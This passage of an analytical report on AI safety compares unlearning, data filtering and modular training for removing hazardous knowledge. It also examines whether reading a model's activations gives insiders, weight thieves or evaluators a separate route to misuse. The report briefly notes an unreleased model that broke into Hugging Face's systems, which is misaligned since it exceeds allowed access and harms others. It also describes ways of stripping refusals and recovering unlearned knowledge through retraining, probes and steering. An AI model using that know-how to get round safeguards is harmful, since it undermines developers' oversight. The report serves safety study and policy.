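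Two models can have matching outputs but very different amounts of hidden knowledge. In this experiment, the difference came from what their weights contained before distillation. Distillation passes on only what reaches the outputs, so it does not transfer knowledge that survives solely in an unlearned model's weights or activations.

Lee and colleagues therefore tried unlearning a model by standard methods and distilling the result into a new network. The student always relearned the forbidden subject more slowly than the unlearned model, and sometimes nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The quality of the unlearning still mattered. In an arithmetic test where the models were to forget multiplication and division, RMU left a model with 6.8% accuracy on those problems and only 62% on addition and subtraction. Another method left a model with 1.3% and 80%, and its student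 was more robust.

Training a new network costs nearly as much as training the original, so the team also tried damaging the unlearned model partially and repairing it by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.50 combined with noise of 0.20 becomes 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.06 × 0.20 = 0.212. A larger $\alpha$ made the forgetting more durable but increased the computation needed for repair. At the strongest setting, the method performed as well as filtering while using 60% to 80% of the computation, and the team needed to label only 0.01% of the training data.

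The results were weaker on WMDP. Lee and colleagues shrank the weights of an unlearned Gemma-2-2B by a quarter, added no noise, and repaired it with text amounting to 0.015% of the original training data. The model relearned hazardous knowledge more slowly, but its general-knowledge score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The team attributes the weaker results to the small amount of repair. They may be right, but nobody has shown the full benefit in a model of practical size.

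### Putting the knowledge where it can be cut out

Developers might want to keep hazardous knowledge available to some users, such as vaccine researchers, and remove it for everyone else. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes controlling which weights each piece of training text can change, so that knowledge of one subject collects in a part of the network that developers can later delete.

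Shilov and colleagues refined the idea. Text that a classifier labels as forbidden updates only a small set of reserved weights. On text labelled safe, the model runs with those weights switched off, so it learns to work without them. Text the classifier is unsure about updates all the weights as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The method's main advantage is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. In a test with English and Spanish children's stories, the team left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens (0.7% of the unlabelled amount). Once the labelled text had concentrated Spanish in the reserved weights, training stored most of the Spanish from the unlabelled text there too.

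They then trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and confined biology to the reserved part. To bring its predictions on biology articles back to the level of an ordinary model, they had to retrain it on 92 million tokens of biology. A strictly filtered model also needed 92 million, a loosely filtered one 85 million, and a model unlearned with RMU only 13 million. The method made training on general knowledge about 5% to 6% less efficient. The models were too small for WMDP to be informative, so Shilov and colleagues relied on the models' text prediction and don't claim to have removed a dangerous ability.

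In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to several subjects at once. They gave a model with 800 million weights a small module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching off a module approximated a model trained without that subject, and one training run replaced the five that filtering would have needed. Further training recovered the removed subjects about as slowly as in filtered models, but the test used only about half a million tokens. They expect longer training to recover some of the knowledge even from filtered models.

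All these methods need a new training run. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move knowledge that finished mixture-of-experts models already had. These models divide each MLP into many blocks called experts and use a router to pick a few for each token. The researchers added eight new experts to every layer, trained the router to send text on the forbidden subject to them, and then deleted the new experts. The table shows the biology scores for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B at each stage.

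| Version | WMDP biology |
|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% |
| New experts deleted, then light RMU | 32.4% |
| The 32.4% version after further ordinary training | 63.0% |
| Further training with the experts attached, then deletion | 42.8% |

Deleting the experts removed only about a third of the above-chance score, and RMU removed the rest. Jin and colleagues emphasise the 42.8% result, which is well below the 78.3% that a model unlearned with RMU alone scored after the same training. But a developer gets that figure only by doing the training while the new experts are still attached, and someone who downloads the public model doesn't have them. For that person, the 63.0% is the better guide, although the team measured it on an earlier version of the model. The training text contained no life-science material, so most of the gain must have come from biology that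 the remaining weights still held. The method improves on RMU, but it still leaves something in the model to read.

### Damage to harmless neighbours

The RMU version of Llama-3-8B did badly on the 100 safe biology questions that Diamant and colleagues wrote, and so did at least one other model. The table shows the share each model answered correctly.

| | Llama-3-8B | Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 100% | 98% |
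| RMU | 26% | 47% |
| ELM | 48% | 28% |
| NPO | 36% | 26% |
| SimNPO | 29% | 67% |
| OrthoGrad | 38% | 36% |

Every method severely damaged performance on the safe neighbouring questions. Broader tests can miss this damage. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score on those questions by 51 points, but lowered its general-knowledge score by only about one point and its school and college biology score by about three. The best result in the table, SimNPO on Zephyr-7B, came from a model that had also forgotten much less of the hazardous material.

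GPT-5.2 wrote these questions, and no specialist checked the biology set, though a human expert checked a matching set on cybersecurity. Oddly, Llama-3-8B got every question right, although it scored 69% on WMDP and 60% on general knowledge. The questions may be easy, or their wording may give the answers away. Either would make the 26% score look worse, because the model would have failed questions that required little knowledge. With RMU, the failures probably occur because the scrambling extends to activations on neighbouring subjects, so harmless facts can remain in the weights without being usable.

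Removing experts caused a similar loss. Jin and colleagues report that ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the general-knowledge test but account for 57% to 75% of the drop in score. Another of their models, Intern-S2, scored 68.2% on these subjects after deletion and RMU, compared with 85.8% after RMU alone. They take this as a sign that deletion removes knowledge, whereas RMU only suppresses answers. A medical student using the public model would see it as a loss, and both views can be correct because hazardous and medical knowledge share some of the same facts.

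Filtering can also weaken a model's knowledge of related subjects. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, leaving out biology articles made the model worse at predicting articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. A model that doesn't know a subject will usually know less about related ones, so some of this damage is expected when the knowledge is truly absent. Damage far greater than in a filtered model is suspicious, but Diamant and colleagues had no filtered model for comparison.

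### Facts a model could work out

Even if filtering removes every document that states a fact, a model may still be able to infer the fact from the remaining data. If a developer deleted every sentence that says Canberra is Australia's capital, the model could still learn that Parliament House and most foreign embassies are in Canberra, and infer that it is the capital. It couldn't infer an invented author's favourite food this way, because nothing else in the training data depends on it.

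*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that early language models sometimes gained knowledge "seemingly not present in their training data". One mundane explanation is that the knowledge was present, in passages of documents about something else. The paper also notes that unwanted text often appears in otherwise harmless documents, which is a reason to filter individual tokens. A model that seems to have inferred a fact may therefore have learned it from text that the filter missed.

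Roland and colleagues removed text on particular topics from models' training data, then compared each model with an ordinary one partway through its training. A model that had read no children's stories about deadlines predicted such stories as well as the ordinary model did after 65% of its training, since most of what a deadline story requires is in other stories. For more technical subjects, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights. This is mildly reassuring, because the gap should have narrowed if larger models were inferring the missing material. But the comparison is based on how well the models predict text, and they are tiny by current standards.

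Deep Ignorance doesn't settle the matter either. Its models have 6.9 billion weights, weren't trained to follow instructions, and answered each question immediately. A much stronger model that can reason for many pages might work out more from general chemistry and biology than they did. How much more would depend on the kind of fact. A model that knows how egg proteins behave when heated could probably work out roughly how to make a soufflé without having read a recipe, but it would be guessing at the oven temperature and time. If the missing fact is a measurement that had to be made in a laboratory, reasoning can narrow the range but can't replace the experiment.

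An inferred answer would also complicate the control. It would appear in the activations only after the model had worked it out, so a probe that found it would be detecting a new conclusion, not a memory that survived unlearning. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to let the filtered model reason for as long as the unlearned one before probing either.

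## Does access to a model's internals make a separate route to misuse?

Filtering training data does nothing for models that are already trained. Most of those probably hold some hazardous knowledge, so it matters who can read their activations. Reading activations is a separate route to misuse only if it gives people hazardous information that they couldn't get more easily in another way, and people who can read activations usually have other options.

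| Who | What they can reach | What they could do without reading activations |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who downloads an open-weight model | Weights and activations | Prompt the model freely or retrain it |
| A thief of a closed model's weights | Weights and activations, without the developer's filters | The same, with enough computing power |
| Staff of a laboratory | Depends on the job | Ask a version with weaker safeguards |
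| Outside evaluators | Usually prompts only | Ask a version with weaker safeguards, if they have one |
| Users of hosted interpretability tools | Activations, through an interface | Download the model, if its weights are public |

### People who hold the weights

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers studied how much harm an attacker could do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed that the attacker had technical skill, data on the subject and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. Further training brought the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to zero and largely preserved its abilities. The team also trained versions to do well on biology or cybersecurity tasks, with access to a web browser.

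On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it beat the human expert baseline of about 20%, but it still fell far short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Its cybersecurity scores hardly changed. The released model had never refused those tasks, so the team had no refusals to remove. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly and giving up too soon.

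The team compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High", the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The version of o3 in the biology tests did not refuse requests either. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lost on the others. The two were about level on tests from SecureBio, a non-profit. An internal advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach "High" even after this training, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

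Wallace and colleagues had the model's weights and activations and some of the best training tools in the industry, but none of the methods they describe involves reading activations. They attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding a browser. Reading a fact from a model's activations is less useful if the model can search the web, because it can often look the fact up. But the study doesn't show whether reading activations would have helped, and the team acknowledge that they may not have drawn out everything the model knew.

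OpenAI removed some hazardous text from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. After similar training to remove refusals, gpt-oss performed about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model whose biology data had not been cut in this way. Partial filtering therefore seems to have left most of gpt-oss's biology knowledge intact, which is expected given how few documents a model needs to relearn a subject.

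On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss, and OpenAI counted this in favour of release. This is an argument from marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already get. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on marginal risk alone and want developers to consider absolute risk as well. If each new open model scored two points higher than the last, each release would look like a small step, but ten releases would add 20 points.

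Reading activations adds very little for someone who holds the weights. Łucki and colleagues tried both a lens and brief retraining on an RMU model, and retraining recovered far more of the unlearned knowledge. Retraining also produces a model that answers in sentences.

Someone who steals a closed model's weights has the same choice and also escapes the classifiers that the developer runs around the model. Google acknowledges in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that anyone who obtains or alters the weights may be able to remove every safeguard. It also reasons that the groups that would gain most from a model's help with weapons have modest resources and are unlikely to steal the weights. A more capable thief could pass the model on to them. In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic judges this unlikely, because the thief would have to make the model widely available without Anthropic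 noticing and shutting it down.

### Staff and contractors

People inside a company can still use a model that it withholds from the public. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2 that it had no current plans to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). The safety of such a model depends on which staff can use it and which safeguards apply to their requests.

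The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes Anthropic's account of a large gap in those safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological and chemical classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted them, and many had no screening that could have stopped even the less sophisticated people Anthropic worries about. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off logging.

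Anthropic later had one of its models check every message people had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and 757 of them came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the safety-testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring, though a model checking for harmful content could miss a careful person who asked only ordinary-looking questions. The models may also have refused some requests, since refusal training doesn't depend on classifiers.

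The contractors used a chat window, where any of them could have asked for hazardous information in plain words, with no filter on the reply and no record for anyone to review. An insider would need a special reason to train a probe instead.

A few contractors went further and exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, which they used outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key also gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block biological content. Nobody took any weights. The access was again through text and did not require the model's internals.

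### Safeguards that work on text

Reading a model's activations could be a separate route to misuse because it takes information from a point between the prompt and the reply, while the usual safeguards act on the prompt and the reply. Refusal training changes the reply, classifiers screen both, and developers review stored conversations for signs of misuse.

If a company forbids its assistant to name the capital of Australia, an employee could still type the question into an internal tool and use a lens to read "Canberra" at a middle layer before the model refuses. The output classifier would receive a harmless refusal, and a reviewer reading the log would find a question that the model declined. Only a classifier on the prompt could detect the misuse.

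A probe might avoid even that. Shrivastava and Holtzman's probes needed only a sentence naming a country or an occupation, which no reasonable filter would block. But a user would first need answers to train the probes on.

Unlearning has a similar weakness. As Łucki and colleagues point out, the developers of RMU assumed an attacker with only black-box access, so a low score after RMU is weak evidence about what a person inside the company could recover. Lenses and probes fail on RMU models, but changing the activations works, so a company that relied on RMU would be at greater risk from an employee with a steering tool than from one with a lens.

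Whether this amounts to serious misuse depends on what the person extracts. In its Risk Report, Anthropic assumes that someone without expertise would need to ask a model dozens of questions over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. It therefore worries most about jailbreaks that work across the whole subject and keep the model's answers detailed and correct, and less about those that work briefly or make the model much less capable. Anthropic says it isn't sure of this assumption, since a person might get a detailed plan in one session and then carry on without the model.

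By that standard, reading activations does badly, because probes and lenses return little information at a time and verbalisers produce false details. Steering comes closest, but it can make the model's replies worse. For a person who needs sustained help, the most important route is the model's text, which the ordinary safeguards protect.

### Activations without weights

In two situations, reading activations might still give someone information they couldn't get another way. In the first, the person can access the activations but can't copy or retrain the model. In the second, the model holds a fact that no prompting or retraining makes it write.

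Hosted interpretability tools create the first situation. A service runs a model on its own computers and lets users apply a lens or a steering vector through a web page or an API. If the model's weights are public, a user could download it instead, though the largest open models are too big for most people to run. Even for those models, ordinary prompting is a strong alternative to these tools, as it was on the censored DeepSeek-R1.

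The problem would be harder if a developer offered such tools for a closed model with strong classifiers. Customers could not remove the model's safeguards, but the classifiers might not cover what the tools return. The developer could screen a verbaliser's answer like any other reply because it is text, but no classifier could judge a probe's output, which is a number whose meaning only the user knows.

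Raw activations would be even harder to police. If one layer of a model produces 4,096 numbers per token, stored in two bytes each, its activations for a thousand 20-token prompts take up about 160 megabytes. The weights of a seven-billion-parameter model take up about 14 gigabytes in the same format. A download limit meant to stop weight theft would probably not block the activations, so a company would have to control access to them directly.

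Some employees may be in the same position as these customers. In October 2024, Anthropic's planned security measures included giving its researchers tools "without direct access to model weights" (Anthropic, 2026). This is a sensible precaution against theft, and it could also mean that a researcher can read activations but cannot retrain the model. Asking a version of the model with weaker safeguards would still be easier, unless the researcher is also barred from using one.

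The second situation is rarer than it sounds. Gekhman and colleagues' probes picked out some answers that the model never wrote, but only after somebody had put those answers on the list. A person who had narrowed the oven temperature for a soufflé to four possibilities might need fewer attempts if they used a probe to find which one the model's activations favour. People who already know enough to draw up such a list could conceivably use a probe the same way for hazardous purposes, but none of the experiments shows that it would help them more than asking the model to judge each candidate.

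### What the companies' safety frameworks cover

Large developers publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the protections required at each level of ability. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all treat the weights as something to guard.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) introduced stricter protections to make the company's models harder to misuse and to keep their weights from being stolen. But in the same month, Anthropic narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. In its Risk Report of February 2026, it considers theft very hard for most attackers, but similarly excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that claim. These groups also have the best chance of using a model's internals well.

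For models that reach its misuse thresholds, Google recommends a security level that includes measures against insiders, and suggests background checks and dedicated risk teams as examples. OpenAI (2026) promises to encrypt unreleased weights and use access controls such as approval by several people. It makes these commitments in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May to explain how its practices meet Californian and European rules.

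The companies are less strict about what staff may ask an unreleased model. Google requires safeguards against misuse only when it deploys a model externally. For now, it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by insiders. Its rules for the risk that AI will speed up AI research also cover high-risk uses inside the company.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars deployment of a model rated "High" until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. It requires safeguards during development, regardless of release plans, only at the next level, "Critical". The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that a "High" rating in biology or chemistry triggers security controls immediately but misuse safeguards only for external deployment. OpenAI could therefore keep such a model in-house with well-guarded weights and no required limits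 on the questions authorised staff ask it.

The rules may be changing, as OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes the growing risks of developing and testing models internally. OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its coming model Astra might be at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The events behind the rewrite concern what models do, not what staff might read from their internals.

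In these documents, none of the three companies discusses reading activations as a way to obtain hazardous knowledge. Anthropic's Risk Report has the fullest list of routes, with eight ways a person might get persistent help with a weapon. They include jailbreaks, abuse of an exemption for trusted users, theft of the weights, and a series of innocent-looking questions. Anthropic redacted one of the eight, and the other seven don't involve activations.

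OpenAI and Google each have a provision that might apply. OpenAI limits "interface access to model parameters" to authorised staff, restricts how fast they can use it, and monitors them. Google lists hardening such interfaces among its security measures. Parameters are the weights, and a tool that returns activations doesn't return weights, so a company could reasonably interpret the rule either way.

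The omission is defensible if reading activations gives insiders little beyond what they can ask for in words. It would also be easy to fix. A company could state that its rules on interfaces to parameters cover activations, and log the outputs of interpretability tools as it logs conversations. The episode with Anthropic's contractors is a reason for the logging, since it went unnoticed for eleven months on a system that kept no reviewable record.

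### Should outside evaluators get internal access?

The question is most practical for outside evaluators, because developers are deciding now what to show them. Some evaluators already work with models that have weaker safeguards than the public versions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that, after incidents in outside testers' systems, the company asked every organisation that tests pre-release models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of best practices.

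Reading a model's activations gives little extra power to do harm to an evaluator who can already ask an unfiltered version anything. It would give more to an evaluator who has only the public version. A developer could therefore let evaluators read activations if it already trusts them with unfiltered text access. Giving them the weights is riskier, because a copy can leak and can't be recalled.

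The main argument for internal access is that prompts alone can badly mislead an evaluator. An evaluator limited to prompting the RMU model that Łucki and colleagues tested might have certified that the hazardous knowledge was gone. Evaluators already have the answers that probes need.

However, giving more people internal access creates more chances for theft or tampering, and an evaluator's systems may be less secure than the developer's. Evaluators can also misread internal evidence, since optimised changes to activations raised scores even in the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues. An evaluator without a filtered model for comparison could report hidden knowledge that isn't there, and the developer could delay a harmless model as a result.

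Much of the disagreement depends on what leaves the developer's computers. An evaluator could send in questions with their answers, and the developer's system could train a probe, test it and return only the total score. A test of 1,273 questions has 1,274 possible totals, so the score carries at most about 10.3 bits, compared with up to 2,546 bits for the individual answers. The evaluator would learn whether the knowledge is present and little else. The system would have to refuse repeated tests on tiny subsets, because those could reveal the answers one by one. It could also run a brief retraining test, return only the score and delete the retrained copy.

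This arrangement works better for tests that produce scores than for tests that produce text. An evaluator who uses a verbaliser or steers a model has to read the resulting text to judge it, and that text may be hazardous if the tool works. The developer could send it only to vetted specialists, as it would with the replies of an unfiltered model. The evaluator must also trust that the developer ran the test on the right model and reported the result honestly, which is awkward because outside evaluations are meant to avoid relying on the developer's word.

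The frameworks leave most decisions about outside review to the companies. OpenAI states that it "may" consult outside experts, including independent evaluators, but makes no promise about what they can inspect. Google involves outside parties where it considers this appropriate, and the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the limited external accountability. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has had the power to request an external review of its Risk Reports. The Next Web reported that the trust had not used this power by mid-August.

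*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) is an outside review of part of Anthropic's February report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR had no complaint about how the company presented the available evidence, but it found fault with the argument. A reviewer can do that much from documents, but finding out whether a model still holds knowledge that its developer believes it has unlearned would require access to test the model. For a method like RMU, that means changing the model's activations or weights.
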